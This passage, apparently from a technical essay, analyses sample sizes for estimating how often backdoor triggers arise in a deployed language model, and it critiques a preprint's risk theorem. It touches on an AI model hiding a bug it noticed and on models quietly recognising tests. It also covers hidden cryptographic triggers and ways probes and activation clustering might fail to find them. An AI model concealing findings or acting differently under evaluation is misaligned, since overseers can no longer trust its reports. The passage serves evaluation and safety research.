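would therefore leave less than a probability η of seeing no flags. With 3,000 inputs, a sensitivity of 0.9 and η = 0.05, the ceiling is about 0.11%. This is the same calculation as for the tester who needed about 3,000 queries to find a one-in-a-thousand trigger, now with an allowance for triggers that the probe misses. It is approximate only in being slightly cautious.

Because the tolerance in this case is no larger than the prevalence itself, the ceiling falls in proportion to 1/m rather than 1/√m, so ten times as many inputs make it ten times lower. A perfect probe that flags none of 3,000 inputs rules out any prevalence above 0.1%, whereas estimating a prevalence to within 0.1 percentage points would take about 1.8 million inputs by Hoeffding's formula.

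Few probes are specific enough to give such a result, though. A model without triggers has a 90% chance of passing 3,000 inputs with no false alarm only if the probe raises fewer than about one false alarm per 28,000 inputs. If the probe with a specificity of 0.9 flagged none of 3,000 inputs, the evaluator should suspect a software fault, because that result would be extremely improbable.

### Whether a better method could use fewer samples

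Bernstein's inequality gives a sufficient number of samples. The two-point argument that limited the black-box tester also applies here, so it limits how far a better analysis of the same flags could reduce that number.

Suppose the prevalence is either p or p + 2t. An evaluator whose estimate is reliably within t of the truth can tell which of these it is. The flag rates in the two cases differ by 2γt, so after m inputs the expected numbers of flags differ by 2mγt. Chance moves the number of flags by about √(mq(1 − q)). As long as this scatter is much larger than the difference, both cases produce much the same counts, and no analysis can separate them. For the difference to catch up with the scatter, m has to be of the order of

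q(1 − q) / (γ²t²)

which is also the leading term in Bernstein's formula. More careful accounting gives the constant in front. At η = 0.05 it is about 0.8, against 7.4 in Bernstein's inequality and 3.8 in the normal approximation. For the probe with both rates at 0.9, this means that no method could reliably tell a prevalence of 1% from one of 2% with fewer than about 5,000 inputs, where Bernstein's inequality asks for 45,000. So there is room to improve the constant but not the dependence on γ, t and the flag rate.

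Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, derive the same expression differently. They study language models that grade other models' answers, so a judge takes the place of the probe in the same statistical problem. In the notation used here, each ungraded answer contributes γ²/(q(1 − q)) of Fisher information, a standard measure of how much one observation can reveal about an unknown quantity. When the error rates are known, no unbiased estimate can have a variance below q(1 − q)/(mγ²), which is exactly the variance of p̂. Srivastava uses the simpler upper bound 1/(4mγ²), which equals the variance when the flag rate is one half.

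The limit applies to methods that use only the probe's yes-or-no answers, not the scores behind them. A score far above the threshold is usually stronger evidence than one just over it, so an evaluator who used the scores directly might need fewer inputs. But they would have to know how scores are distributed with and without the property, instead of just two error rates.

### Many inputs from one user

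All these numbers apply only to independent draws. Random draws from the complete record of a deployment are independent even if a few people send most of the traffic, because each draw is made without regard to the others. Samples are not independent if the evaluator receives the data in blocks, such as the full histories of some users or every message in a set of long conversations. For example, toxic prompts come mostly from a small group of users, so twenty prompts from one of those users give little more information than two or three would about how common toxic prompts are overall.

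Survey statisticians have a simple formula for the loss. If every user contributes n inputs, and the verdicts on two inputs from the same user have a correlation ρ, the variance of the flag rate is

1 + (n − 1)ρ

times what it would be with independent inputs. Take 58 users with 20 inputs each, 1,160 in all, which is just above the 1,153 in the table. With a correlation of 0.3 the factor is 6.7. The sample is then worth about 173 independent inputs, and an honest interval is about 2.6 times as wide as the evaluator thinks.

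An evaluator who doesn't know the correlation can instead treat each user as a single observation. The share of a user's inputs that are flagged is still between 0 and 1, and different users are more plausibly independent, so Hoeffding's inequality applies with the number of users in place of m. If the users contribute equally, the evaluator needs 1,153 of them for a tolerance of 5 points. If they don't, Kish's effective sample size replaces the number of users. It is 1 divided by the sum of the squares of the users' shares of the inputs, so a single user who supplies a tenth of the inputs keeps it below 100, however many other users there are. Dobi and colleagues also display this number on their dashboards to show how much precision they lose to uneven weights.

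Averaging over time has a similar problem. Pinterest averages its estimates over seven days to smooth them. This would divide the variance by seven if the days were independent, but topics and labelling errors persist from one day to the next. If every pair of days in the week had a correlation of 0.3, Dobi and colleagues' formula would make the variance of the average 2.8 times as large as it would be with independent days, so a week would reduce the variance only as much as two and a half independent days. They also report that in many policy areas sampling error is not the main cause of day-to-day movement. Borderline labelling decisions and shifts in topic matter more, and a larger sample would not reduce the effect of either.

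### Checking the results early

Someone who monitors a live service usually checks the estimate every day and stops when it seems clear enough, for example when the upper end of the interval falls below an acceptable prevalence. But the failure probability η applies only to one interval at a sample size m chosen in advance, and each further check is another chance for the interval to miss the true value. With ordinary 95% intervals and ten equally spaced checks, the probability of at least one miss is about 19%. An evaluator who checked the interval after every input and never had to stop would be certain to see a miss eventually.

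Stopping the measurement early because the prevalence looks low also tends to make the estimate too low, since the measurement is more likely to stop when chance has made the prevalence look low.

An evaluator who plans a fixed number of looks can correct for them by dividing η by that number and using the smaller value each time. Because the sample size grows only with the logarithm of 1/η, thirty looks require a little less than twice as many inputs as one.

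Confidence sequences let the evaluator stop at any time. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each look at the data, such that with probability at least 1 − η all of them contain the true prevalence. One simple construction allows an error probability of η/(j(j + 1)) at the j-th look, which is η/2 at the first and η/6 at the second. These probabilities sum to at most η however many looks there are, and Hoeffding's inequality gives the width of each interval.

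With γ = 0.8 and η = 0.05, an evaluator who looks only once, after 1,200 inputs, gets a tolerance of 4.9 points. At 1,200 inputs, the tolerance is 7.5 points for an evaluator who has looked after every 100 inputs and 10.8 points for one who has looked after every input. Sharper constructions narrow this gap but don't close it.

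## Does the published guarantee for deployment risk hold?

The sample sizes above are for prevalence. Srivastava promises an estimate of deployment risk, which also depends on how much harm the model does when a trigger arrives. His Theorem 8.3 covers a probe whose sensitivity and specificity the evaluator knows. It states that the estimated risk will lie within t of the true risk, with probability at least 1 − η, if the evaluator has

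m ≥ (18 / (γ²t²)) × ln(12/η)

independent samples from deployment and at least as many from the evaluation distribution. For γ = 0.8 and t = η = 0.05, this comes to 61,658 of each.

The theorem is false as stated. In a version of the 1,000-input example, its estimate of the risk settles at 0.012 when the true risk is 0.1, however much data the evaluator collects. A small change fixes the estimator, but the probe then cancels out of it, and 738 deployment samples are enough. The prevalence part of the proof is sound.

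These corrections are original calculations, and checking most of them takes only the 1,000 inputs and some arithmetic. Srivastava posted the paper as a single-author preprint on 19 February 2026, and it appears to have no revised version, erratum or formal reply. A commentary on a personal blog, *אִם יִרְצֶה הַשֵּׁם*, praises the paper's rigour and repeats the formula without testing the proof. The commentary gives a sample size of about 3,600 for γ = 0.5, t = 0.1 and η = 0.05, but the formula gives 39,461.

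### The proof, step by step

The proof starts from the formula for deployment risk, R = pℓ₁ + (1 − p)ℓ₀. The evaluator estimates the prevalence p and the average losses ℓ₁ and ℓ₀ separately, then puts the estimates into the formula. Srivastava uses the corrected flag rate, p̂, as the estimate of p.

The losses need a correction too. The evaluator can't sort outputs by whether the property was really present, only by whether the probe flagged the input. Call the average loss on flagged inputs f and the average loss on unflagged inputs u. False alarms pull f towards ℓ₀, and missed triggers pull u towards ℓ₁. To undo the mixing, the paper uses

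estimate of ℓ₁ = (α₀f − (1 − α₀)u) / γ

estimate of ℓ₀ = (α₁u − (1 − α₁)f) / γ

The proof then splits the error in the estimated risk into parts from p, ℓ₁ and ℓ₀. If the estimate of each is within t/3 of its true value, the estimated risk should be within t of the true risk.

Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that an estimate is off by more than t/3. For the prevalence, the bound is 2·exp(−2mγ²t²/9). Each loss estimate depends on two averages, f and u, so the proof allows an error of γt/6 in each, which gives a bound of 4·exp(−mγ²t²/18).

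The last step is a union bound, the rule that the probability of at least one failure is at most the sum of the separate failure probabilities. Each of the three estimates is allowed a failure probability of η/3. With the numbers above, the prevalence estimate needs 13,465 samples and the loss estimates need 61,658, so the loss estimates determine the total.

Even if every step were right, this sample size would be about four times what the argument requires. The weights on f and u in the estimate of ℓ₁ are α₀ and 1 − α₀, which add up to 1, so an error of γt/3 in each average would be acceptable. The same holds for ℓ₀, so the requirement drops to 15,415 samples. The printed proof also contains an abandoned attempt with a constant of 2 instead of 18, followed by a statement that this is insufficient and an update to the theorem.

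### A correction without the group sizes

In the earlier example, 100 of the 1,000 deployment inputs are triggers, and the probe correctly classifies 90% of the triggers and 90% of the other inputs. If every trigger does the maximum harm (ℓ₁ = 1) and no other input does any (ℓ₀ = 0), the true risk is 0.1.

The probe flags 90 triggers and 90 harmless inputs, so f is 0.5. Of the 820 unflagged inputs, 10 are triggers, so u is about 0.012. The published formula gives (0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.012) / 0.8 = 0.56 for the loss on triggers, but the true value is 1.

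The rarer the property, the worse the estimate becomes. This is where the formulas end up with unlimited deployment data, for the same probe and the same losses:

| Prevalence | Estimate of ℓ₁ (true value 1) | Estimate of ℓ₀ (true value 0) | Estimated risk | True risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 10% | 0.56 | −0.05 | 0.012 | 0.100 |
| 1% | 0.09 | −0.01 | −0.008 | 0.010 |

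At a prevalence of 10%, the estimated risk is off by 0.088, well outside the tolerance of 0.05. With 61,658 samples there is little chance variation left, so the evaluator would miss the tolerance almost every time, not at most one time in twenty. At 1% the estimate of average harm is below zero. (The formula is right at 50% only because the probe's two error rates are equal.)

An even simpler case is a probe that never raises a false alarm. Every flagged input is then a trigger, so f already equals ℓ₁ and needs no correction, but the formula still divides it by γ. With a sensitivity of 0.7 and a true ℓ₁ of 0.9, the result is 1.29, although the loss cannot exceed 1. The proof also assumes that the two estimated losses never differ by more than 1, but in this case they can.

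The correction is wrong because it treats averages as totals. A probe that wrongly flags a tenth of the harmless inputs moves about a tenth of their total harm into the flagged group. How far this shifts the group's average depends on the group's size, but the formula doesn't include group sizes.

The paper's proof that the estimates are unbiased multiplies f by the share of flagged inputs and u by the share of unflagged ones, after which the unwanted terms cancel. But the estimator itself omits these multipliers. The last line of the proof also mistakenly gives ℓ₁, when the algebra leads to pγℓ₁/γ, which is pℓ₁.

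### Too few triggers in the test set

The theorem requires both evaluation and deployment samples, and the proof uses the evaluation samples to measure the losses. This seems inconsistent with the paper's formulas for f and u, which contain the deployment prevalence. It also brings back the problem the probe was meant to solve.

Hoeffding's inequality applies to an average of m values. The proof sets m to the full number of evaluation samples for both f and u, but f is an average over only the flagged inputs, and a good probe flags very few inputs if the property is rare.

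This would cause little error in the risk if the samples came from deployment. Suppose the probe is perfect and one deployment input in a thousand is a trigger. The theorem's 39,461 samples (for γ = 1) would include about 39 triggers, enough to estimate ℓ₁ only to within about 0.22. But the risk formula multiplies ℓ₁ by p, so the resulting error in the risk is about 0.0002.

Evaluation samples offer no such protection, because triggers can be much rarer in testing than in deployment. In the earlier example, toxic prompts made up one in a thousand test prompts but half of deployment prompts. With the same 39 triggers, the error in the estimated risk is now up to 0.22 × 0.5 = 0.11, more than twice the tolerance. To estimate ℓ₁ to within 0.05, the evaluator needs about 738 toxic prompts, which means collecting about 738,000 random test prompts.

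So the number of samples needed again grows in proportion to 1/ε, as it did for a tester without a probe. Srivastava introduces white-box probing by claiming that the relevant parameter is now γ rather than the rarity of triggers. This is true for prevalence, which the evaluator measures in deployment, but not for a loss measured on the test set.

A less naive formula would not help. Suppose two models have the same internal switch and give the same probe readings. When the switch is on, the first model's replies change in tone but stay harmless, while the second's do serious harm. The first model's deployment risk is 0.01 and the second's is 0.41. The flags from deployment are the same for both, and the test outputs differ only if the test set contains a trigger.

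If one test input in a million is a trigger, there is a 94% chance that 61,658 tests contain none. The evaluator then has the same data for both models, and no single estimate is within 0.05 of both risks. The estimate must therefore fail at least 47% of the time for at least one of the models, while the guarantee allows only 5%. The paper makes essentially the same argument against black-box testers. The argument applies equally to a white-box evaluator who scores outputs only during testing, and if the test set has no triggers at all, no number of tests is enough.

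The evaluator must also assume that triggers are as harmful in deployment as in testing. A toxic prompt from a benchmark may get a milder reply than one from a determined user, and counting flags does not reveal this difference.

Srivastava does address evaluators who lack true deployment data and use a substitute. He writes that if the total variation distance between the substitute and real deployment is at most τ, the substitute adds a bias of at most τL, where L is the gap between the two losses. To keep this bound below 0.05 when L is 0.8, τ has to be at most about 0.06. The toxic-prompt test set is at least 0.499 away from deployment, because their shares of toxic prompts differ by that much. The bound then allows a bias of about 0.4, almost the entire difference in risk between the safe model and the unsafe one. It is therefore useful for a close imitation of deployment, such as recent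 traffic from a similar product, but not for an ordinary test set.

### The repaired estimator does not need the probe

Both problems with the loss estimates disappear if the evaluator scores outputs from deployment and works with totals. Let F be the total loss on flagged inputs divided by m, the number of inputs in the sample, and let U be the total loss on unflagged inputs divided by m. Both are averages over the whole sample (for F, of each input's loss times the probe's reading, 1 or 0), so Hoeffding's inequality applies with the full m.

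The paper's algebra is correct for these quantities:

estimate of pℓ₁ = (α₀F − (1 − α₀)U) / γ

estimate of (1 − p)ℓ₀ = (α₁U − (1 − α₁)F) / γ

In the example, the 90 flagged triggers make F equal to 0.09, and the 10 missed ones make U equal to 0.01. The first line correctly gives (0.081 − 0.001) / 0.8 = 0.1, and the second correctly gives (0.009 − 0.009) / 0.8 = 0. An evaluator who wants ℓ₁ itself can divide the first result by p̂.

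The deployment risk is the sum of the two lines. F appears in the first with the weight α₀ and in the second with the weight −(1 − α₁). Together these make α₀ + α₁ − 1, which is γ, and the γ underneath cancels it. The same happens to U. What remains is

estimated risk = F + U

This is the plain average loss over all inputs, and it does not depend on the probe. The correction only moved harm between triggers and non-triggers, so it cancels out in the total.

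The cancellation is exact in every sample, even if the probe is inaccurate. Suppose the evaluator wrongly believes that the specificity is 0.95 and the sensitivity 0.8. The two parts are then 0.113 and −0.013, which are both wrong but still add up to 0.1. The sum would also be 0.1 if coin flips replaced the probe's readings.

An evaluator who wants only the deployment risk can therefore score the outputs for a random sample of deployment inputs and take the average. Each loss lies between 0 and 1, so Hoeffding's inequality gives the same sample size as for prevalence with a perfect probe, which is 738 for t = η = 0.05. Here is how that compares with Theorem 8.3, again at η = 0.05:

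| Tolerance (t) | Probe quality (γ) | Theorem 8.3, samples from each source | Plain average, deployment samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.05** | 1 | 39,461 | 738 |
| **0.05** | 0.8 | 61,658 | 738 |
| **0.05** | 0.5 | 157,843 | 738 |
| **0.01** | 0.8 | 1,541,430 | 18,445 |

The theorem's number is more than 50 times as large even for a perfect probe, and more than 80 times as large for γ = 0.8.

The theorem requires more judging than the plain average, so the ease of taking probe readings doesn't justify its larger sample size. For the theorem, a person or another model must score 61,658 evaluation outputs, and the evaluator also needs probe readings from deployment. The plain average requires scores for 738 deployment outputs, which an evaluator who has the model and a sample of its deployment inputs can get by running the model on them.

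For the plain average, the inputs must still be independent draws from deployment, and the scores must be accurate. A tolerance of 0.05 is too coarse for a model whose risk is around 0.01. If harm is rare, though, Bernstein's inequality allows a finer tolerance with a practical number of samples, as it did for rare flags.

### What survives

The theorem gives the sample size as Θ(1/(γ²t²)). O means "at most of this order" and Θ means "of exactly this order", so a Θ claim needs two proofs, one that this many samples are enough and one that no method can succeed with substantially fewer. The paper gives an argument only for the first. The abstract uses the weaker O, which matches that argument, but the theorem and the conclusion use Θ.

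Estimating deployment risk does not always require as many samples as the theorem gives. As γ approaches 0, the theorem's number grows without limit, while the plain average still needs 738 samples. The paper suggests that dividing the error better among the three estimates would improve its constants. It would, but removing γ from the formula requires a different estimator.

The number of samples needed to estimate prevalence does depend on γ, as the two-point argument showed. Srivastava applies Hoeffding's inequality correctly here, so the earlier figure of 1,153 deployment samples for t = η = 0.05 and γ = 0.8 still holds. If the evaluator knew ℓ₁ and ℓ₀ from another source, they could also use the prevalence estimate to estimate the risk.

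The repaired formulas are also still useful because they divide the harm between triggers and other inputs, which the plain average cannot do. In the estimate of pℓ₁, each input contributes a number between −(1 − α₀)/γ and α₀/γ, a range of width 1/γ, so Hoeffding's inequality gives the same 1,153 samples as for prevalence. Probe quality matters for dividing the harm, although it does not affect the total.

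This division depends on an unstated assumption in the paper's formulas, that the triggers a probe misses are on average as harmful as the ones it catches. The assumption could easily fail for a probe that catches crude attacks and misses disguised ones. Suppose that in the 1,000 inputs the 90 triggers it catches have a loss of 0.4 each, the 10 it misses have a loss of 1 each, and the other inputs do no harm. Triggers then account for the entire risk of 0.046. The repaired formulas give the correct total but attribute 0.039 of it to triggers and 0.007 to harmless inputs.

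## What does internal access add once deployment samples are available?

The plain average requires samples from deployment but no access to the model's internals. Srivastava's comparison doesn't separate the effects of the two, because his white-box evaluator has both and his black-box evaluators have neither. The table adds the cases of internal access alone and deployment samples alone, with tolerance and failure probability both set to 0.05 and a probe quality of 0.8.

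| | Test inputs only | Deployment samples |
|---|---|---|
| **Outputs only** | Average harm on test inputs; no estimate for deployment | Deployment risk, from 738 scored outputs |
| **Outputs and a probe** | Also the prevalence of triggers among test inputs | Also their prevalence in deployment, from 1,153 probe readings, and how the harm divides between triggers and other inputs |

Deployment samples, available in the right-hand column, make deployment risk measurable with or without a probe. The samples, not the probe, overcome the black-box barrier. Srivastava writes that probing overcomes it "by inspecting model internals directly", though he lists access to deployment samples among his theorem's assumptions.

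Another of his assumptions would make the probe unnecessary even for estimating prevalence. To prove the bounds on behavioural testing, he assumes that the unsafe model responds to every trigger input with an output the safe model would never produce. An evaluator who knew both models, as the tester in those theorems does, could then work out z from each output without error. Real evaluators have no safe version of the model to compare with, so they may still need a probe.

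### A probe on test inputs alone

Suppose a tester has a probe but no deployment samples, only test inputs, of which a fraction ε = 0.001 are triggers. A batch of m inputs contains no triggers with probability (1 − ε)^m. In such a batch, z is 0 throughout, so every flag is a false alarm, and a safe model would produce flags just as often. The tester therefore still needs about 3,000 inputs for a 95% chance of drawing at least one trigger.

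False alarms make the task harder. If both error rates are 10%, the triggers raise the flag rate from 10% to 10.08%. By the normal approximation, a tester using only the flags would need about 1.5 million inputs to tell these rates apart with a 5% chance of error either way.

A very specific probe does help if triggers often lead to normal-looking outputs. In the earlier example, where only a tenth of triggers gave a recognisably bad output, the tester needed 30,000 inputs. A probe with a sensitivity of 0.9 and almost no false alarms would reduce that to about 3,300, but the number would still grow in proportion to 1/ε.

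All of this applies to a tester who waits for triggers to appear and gets only a yes-or-no result from each input. The unsafe model's outputs match the safe model's on ordinary inputs, but its internals may differ because it has to check every input for the trigger. An evaluator with access to the weights might find the mechanism that performs this check without ever seeing a trigger.

In Srivastava's cryptographic construction, each input has two halves, and it is a trigger if a function inside the model turns the second half into the first. Guessing a matching pair is infeasible, and so is working backwards from the first half without the key. But an evaluator who found the function in the weights could choose any second half, compute the first, and have a trigger on the first attempt. Finding the function among billions of weights may be very hard.

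He also argues that scattered triggers defeat activation clustering because they have no features in common. This defence looks for trigger inputs that form their own group in the activations. The argument isn't conclusive, because if the model really has an internal switch that changes its output, some later activations must carry the switch's state, however unrelated the inputs are. A simple classifier may or may not be able to detect that state.

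Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, describe a more general search that uses gradients to find phrases or patterns that trigger unexpected behaviour. Gradients measure how strongly an output responds to small changes in the input or the weights. They argue that access to internals can reveal harmful capabilities "independent of deployment". This is right about whether a trigger exists, since a successful search proves that it does. But how often the trigger comes up depends on what users send, so the search can't measure prevalence or risk.

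### When a probe is worth having

Once an evaluator has deployment samples and can score the outputs, a probe adds nothing to the estimate of total harm. The probe is still useful if the scores miss something, cost too much, or don't measure what the evaluator wants to know.

Some harm does not show in the output. For example, a model asked to review code might reply that it found no bugs, either because it overlooked a bug or because it noticed one and did not report it. Both replies get the same score, so the average score will miss the concealment however large the sample. A probe that responded to concealment could count these cases, but researchers would first have to validate it on cases where they knew what the model had noticed.

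Tlaie and Farrell list semantic entropy probes as a way to measure how often language models hallucinate, that is, make things up. Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers to the same question differ in meaning, so computing it requires generating several answers per question and comparing them. The probe reduces this computation by estimating semantic entropy from the model's activations. Like the original measure, it can miss a hallucination when the model gives the same wrong answer every time.

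Cost is a weaker reason to use internal access if another model can do the grading. Dobi and colleagues report that labelling Pinterest posts with a language model instead of human reviewers cut the delay about 15-fold and the cost more than tenfold. A model can grade 738 outputs cheaply, but having experts investigate 738 suspected cyberattacks would be expensive.

Sometimes an evaluator wants to measure the internal state itself, such as how often a model takes a real conversation for a test. The audit of Claude Opus 4.6 suggested that a model can recognise tests without mentioning it, so the outputs may not reveal the mistake, and a harm score doesn't measure it. Because the evaluator is estimating the prevalence of the state, the sample sizes for prevalence apply directly.

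### Many probe readings and a few labels

When grading is costly, an evaluator can run the probe on many inputs and have experts score only a few of the outputs. Prediction-powered inference combines the two. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives the formula for a refined version called PPI++, with a language model as the cheap grader. A probe can take its place:

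estimate = Ȳ + λ(f_N − f_n)

Experts score the outputs for n randomly chosen inputs, and Ȳ is the average score. The probe flags a share f_n of these inputs and a share f_N of a larger batch of N unlabelled inputs.

The term in brackets corrects for chance variation in which inputs were labelled. Suppose experts find 60 harmful outputs among 536, or 11.2%. The probe flags 19.4% of the same 536 inputs but 18.0% of 20,000 others. The labelled batch probably contains slightly too many triggers, which would make its harm rate a little high. With λ = 0.475, the estimate drops to 10.5%.

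On average f_N and f_n are equal, so the correction averages zero and the estimate is unbiased for any λ chosen in advance. This is true even if the probe is bad and the evaluator doesn't know its sensitivity or specificity. But the labelled and unlabelled inputs must be random draws from the same traffic. If the labelled inputs came from a test set, the correction would also include the difference between testing and deployment.

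The weight λ controls how far the estimate relies on the probe. At 0 it ignores the probe, and at 1 it is the original form of prediction-powered inference. The variance is smallest at

λ = Cov(Y, f) / (Var(f)·(1 + n/N))

where Y is the expert's score for one output and f is 1 if the probe flags the input and 0 if it doesn't. With this λ, the variance of the estimate is

(Var(Y)/n) × (1 − ρ²·N/(N + n))

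where ρ is the correlation between scores and flags. With unlimited probe readings, a share ρ² of the labels becomes unnecessary.

For the probe with both rates at 0.9, ρ² is 0.39 if the prevalence is 10% and outputs are harmful exactly when the property is present. By the normal approximation, an evaluator who wants a 95% interval of ±2 percentage points needs 865 labels without the probe, or 536 labels plus 20,000 probe readings. If each label takes an expert an hour, the probe saves 329 expert hours.

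If the flags are unrelated to harm, both ρ and the best λ are 0, and the estimate is the plain average. In practice the evaluator estimates λ from the labelled data, so a useless probe reduces precision only slightly. Fixing λ at 1 removes this protection. With the same probe and unlimited readings, the evaluator would then need 4% more labels than without a probe. At a prevalence of 1% they would need about nine times as many, because the false alarms would add far more noise than the probe removed.

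Rogan and Gladen's correction divides by γ, so it becomes unstable as γ approaches zero. In Fiedler's simulated comparisons of two models, the 95% intervals from PPI++ contained the true difference about as often as they should, even with poor graders. According to Fiedler, Chen and colleagues found that PPI++'s advantage over Rogan and Gladen's correction was largest when the grader was poor. However, PPI++ generally needs new labels for each model. Fiedler also warns that switching estimators is often the wrong response to a poor grader, and that evaluators should treat every estimate that relies on one with more caution.

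### Choosing which outputs to label

Random labelling spends most of the experts' time on unflagged inputs, where they rarely find anything. In the 1,000-input example, half of the flagged inputs are triggers but only about 1.2% of the unflagged ones are. An evaluator can label flagged inputs more often and then weight each group by its share of the traffic:

estimate = q̂ × (harm rate among labelled flagged inputs) + (1 − q̂) × (harm rate among labelled unflagged inputs)

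The best division gives each group labels in proportion to its share of the traffic multiplied by the standard deviation of its scores. For this probe, each group gets half of the labels, so a flagged input is about 4.6 times as likely to get a label as an unflagged one. The same interval of ±2 points then takes about 320 labels, compared with 536 for PPI++ and 865 for the plain average.

With unlimited probe readings, the share of labels that this saves is

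1 − (√(α₁(1 − α₀)) + √((1 − α₁)α₀))²

The prevalence does not appear in this formula, which makes uneven labelling especially useful for rare properties. The following savings are relative to random labels without a probe, again for outputs that are harmful exactly when the property is present:

| Prevalence | Sensitivity | Specificity | Saved by PPI++ with random labels | Saved by uneven labelling |
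|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.9 | 39% | 64% |
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.99 | 80% | 83% |
| 1% | 0.9 | 0.9 | 7% | 64% |
| 1% | 0.7 | 0.999 | 61% | 67% |

An evaluator can spend too many labels on flagged inputs. If 304 of the 320 labels went to flagged inputs and 16 to unflagged ones, the interval would widen from ±2 points to about ±4.5, and a single harmful output among those 16 would raise the estimate by 5 points. If unflagged inputs got no labels, the estimate would leave out all the harm that the probe fails to flag.

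Pinterest's system guards against that last mistake. Dobi and colleagues add a small constant to every risk score, so that even the lowest-scoring post can be sampled, and they give posts without a score a typical one, such as the day's median. The score affects only a post's chance of being sampled, so if the risk model gets worse over time, the intervals tend to widen but the estimates do not become biased. An evaluator who used a probe to choose what to label would have the same protection.

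### Events too rare to sample

Even good labelling helps little if the sample contains no harmful outputs. Some methods use activations to estimate the probability of events too rare to appear in the sample. They avoid the 1/ε barrier by making assumptions about how the model's activations or outputs vary, which can't be seen from a single yes-or-no result per input.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested methods for estimating how often a model chooses a particular, rarely chosen token as its next word. They used three small models, with one, two and four layers, and eight artificial sources of text in which each token is drawn independently at random. They ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs from each source to get the true probabilities. They then picked tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one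 in 100,000, and gave each method only 65,536 runs of the model. Plain sampling with that budget would almost always give an estimate of zero.

Wu and Hilton tested two importance-sampling methods, which draw inputs from a different distribution that makes the event more common and correct for the change. If a method makes an input 1,000 times as common, each hit on it counts as a thousandth of a hit. One method uses gradients to find individual tokens that make the event more likely. The other takes a random walk through whole inputs, so it can also find combinations of tokens that have this effect only together.

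Importance sampling fails if it cannot find any input that produces the event, but activation extrapolation doesn't need one. Wu and Hilton tried two versions of activation extrapolation. The more elaborate one records the model's last activation vector on each of n inputs and splits each vector into a part along one chosen direction and a remainder. It then combines every first part with every remainder to make n² synthetic vectors, and counts how many would produce the target token.

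Suppose the token appears only when both parts are unusual, and each part is unusual with a probability of one in 10,000. In 65,536 inputs, each part is unusual six or seven times, but almost certainly never both at once. Among the 4.3 billion synthetic vectors, both are unusual about 43 times, which gives the correct probability of one in 100 million. This works only if the parts are independent, and the method ensures only that they are uncorrelated, which is a weaker condition.

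Importance sampling and activation extrapolation both did better than plain sampling, and importance sampling generally did best. Wu and Hilton are still interested in activation extrapolation because it offers new ways to make rare outputs less likely. They argue that importance sampling essentially amounts to standard adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that cause bad outputs and train the model on them.

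They scored each estimate by its ratio to the true probability. For a true probability P and an estimate E, the loss is

P/E − ln(P/E) − 1

An estimate ten times too low gives a loss of 6.7, and one ten times too high gives a loss of 1.4. The loss is infinite when the estimate is zero, and several methods often returned zero. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities, which would be unknown in a real application.

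Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, replace this score with one that stays finite:

loss = ∫ from P to E of (x − P)·(x + c)^(−k) dx

The small constant c keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. The exponent k sets how heavily the loss penalises underestimates relative to overestimates. When c is near zero and k = 1.5, the loss penalises an estimate ten times too low as much as one ten times too high. With a larger k, it penalises underestimates more. Setting k = 2 and c = 0 gives Wu and Hilton's loss. Like theirs, the new loss is smallest when the estimate equals the true probability.

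Parulekar and Liu also propose an estimator that breaks a rare event into more common ones. For example, a probability of one in 100 million is the product of eight steps that each have a probability of one in ten. The method starts with a population of activation vectors and scores each by how close it is to producing the target token. At each step it discards the low scorers, copies the rest and changes the copies slightly, while keeping them similar to the model's usual activations. The estimate is the product of the survival rates at each step. The method needs a statistical description of the usual activations, and errors in that description bias the estimate.

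When over- and underestimates are penalized about equally, the new estimator outperformed the best earlier one on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates are penalized much more, the synthetic-vector method could perform better because it tends to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu conclude that the choice of method should depend on the use, and that auditors looking for catastrophic risks may prefer the method that tends to overestimate.

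Neither paper makes estimates for a real deployment. The experiments use tiny models, single-token events and random text, and importance sampling requires the exact probability of every input, which nobody has for users' conversations. Extrapolation requires only a sample of activations, so it could in principle also estimate how often a probe's score passes an extreme threshold. But if the property is much rarer than the probe's false alarms, the estimate would mostly reflect the false alarms.

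### What outside evaluators can see

Evaluators outside the company often have to use a substitute for deployment data, such as public chat logs or simulated users. If the total variation distance between the substitute and real deployment is τ, the average of any score between 0 and 1 differs by at most τ between the two. Srivastava's limit of τL is smaller, but it assumes that the substitute changes only the share of triggers. Suppose triggers and other inputs are equally harmful on average, so that L is 0, but long conversations do more harm than short ones. A substitute with too many short conversations will then underestimate the risk, even though τL is 0.

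The limit of τ also applies to the prevalence itself. If the probe's error rates are different on the substitute, the error in the corrected flag rate can be as large as τ/γ. Neither limit is much help for rare harms, because even with a τ of 0.01, which would be an excellent match, a substitute could still show about a hundred times the true rate of a harm that affects one conversation in 10,000.

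Someone with samples from both sources can at least test whether τ is large. τ equals the highest Youden's index any classifier could reach in telling the two sources apart. If a classifier correctly identifies 80% of the inputs from each source, τ is at least 0.6. Failing to find such a classifier does not prove that τ is small.

Some evaluators have recently started working inside AI companies. In 2025, Tlaie and Farrell described on-site evaluation as the preferred format but not yet feasible. In October 2026, Anthropic announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that the six METR researchers have company computers, office space and internal tools, and that staff may share information with them as they would with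 a colleague, except for customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture.

The press reports disagree about those exceptions. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes the three categories as off limits, while CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* describes them as grounds for redacting what METR publishes. Customer data presumably include the conversations that an evaluator would sample, so if they are off limits, even the outside team with the most access may have no deployment samples of its own. The reports also don't say whether the team may read activations.

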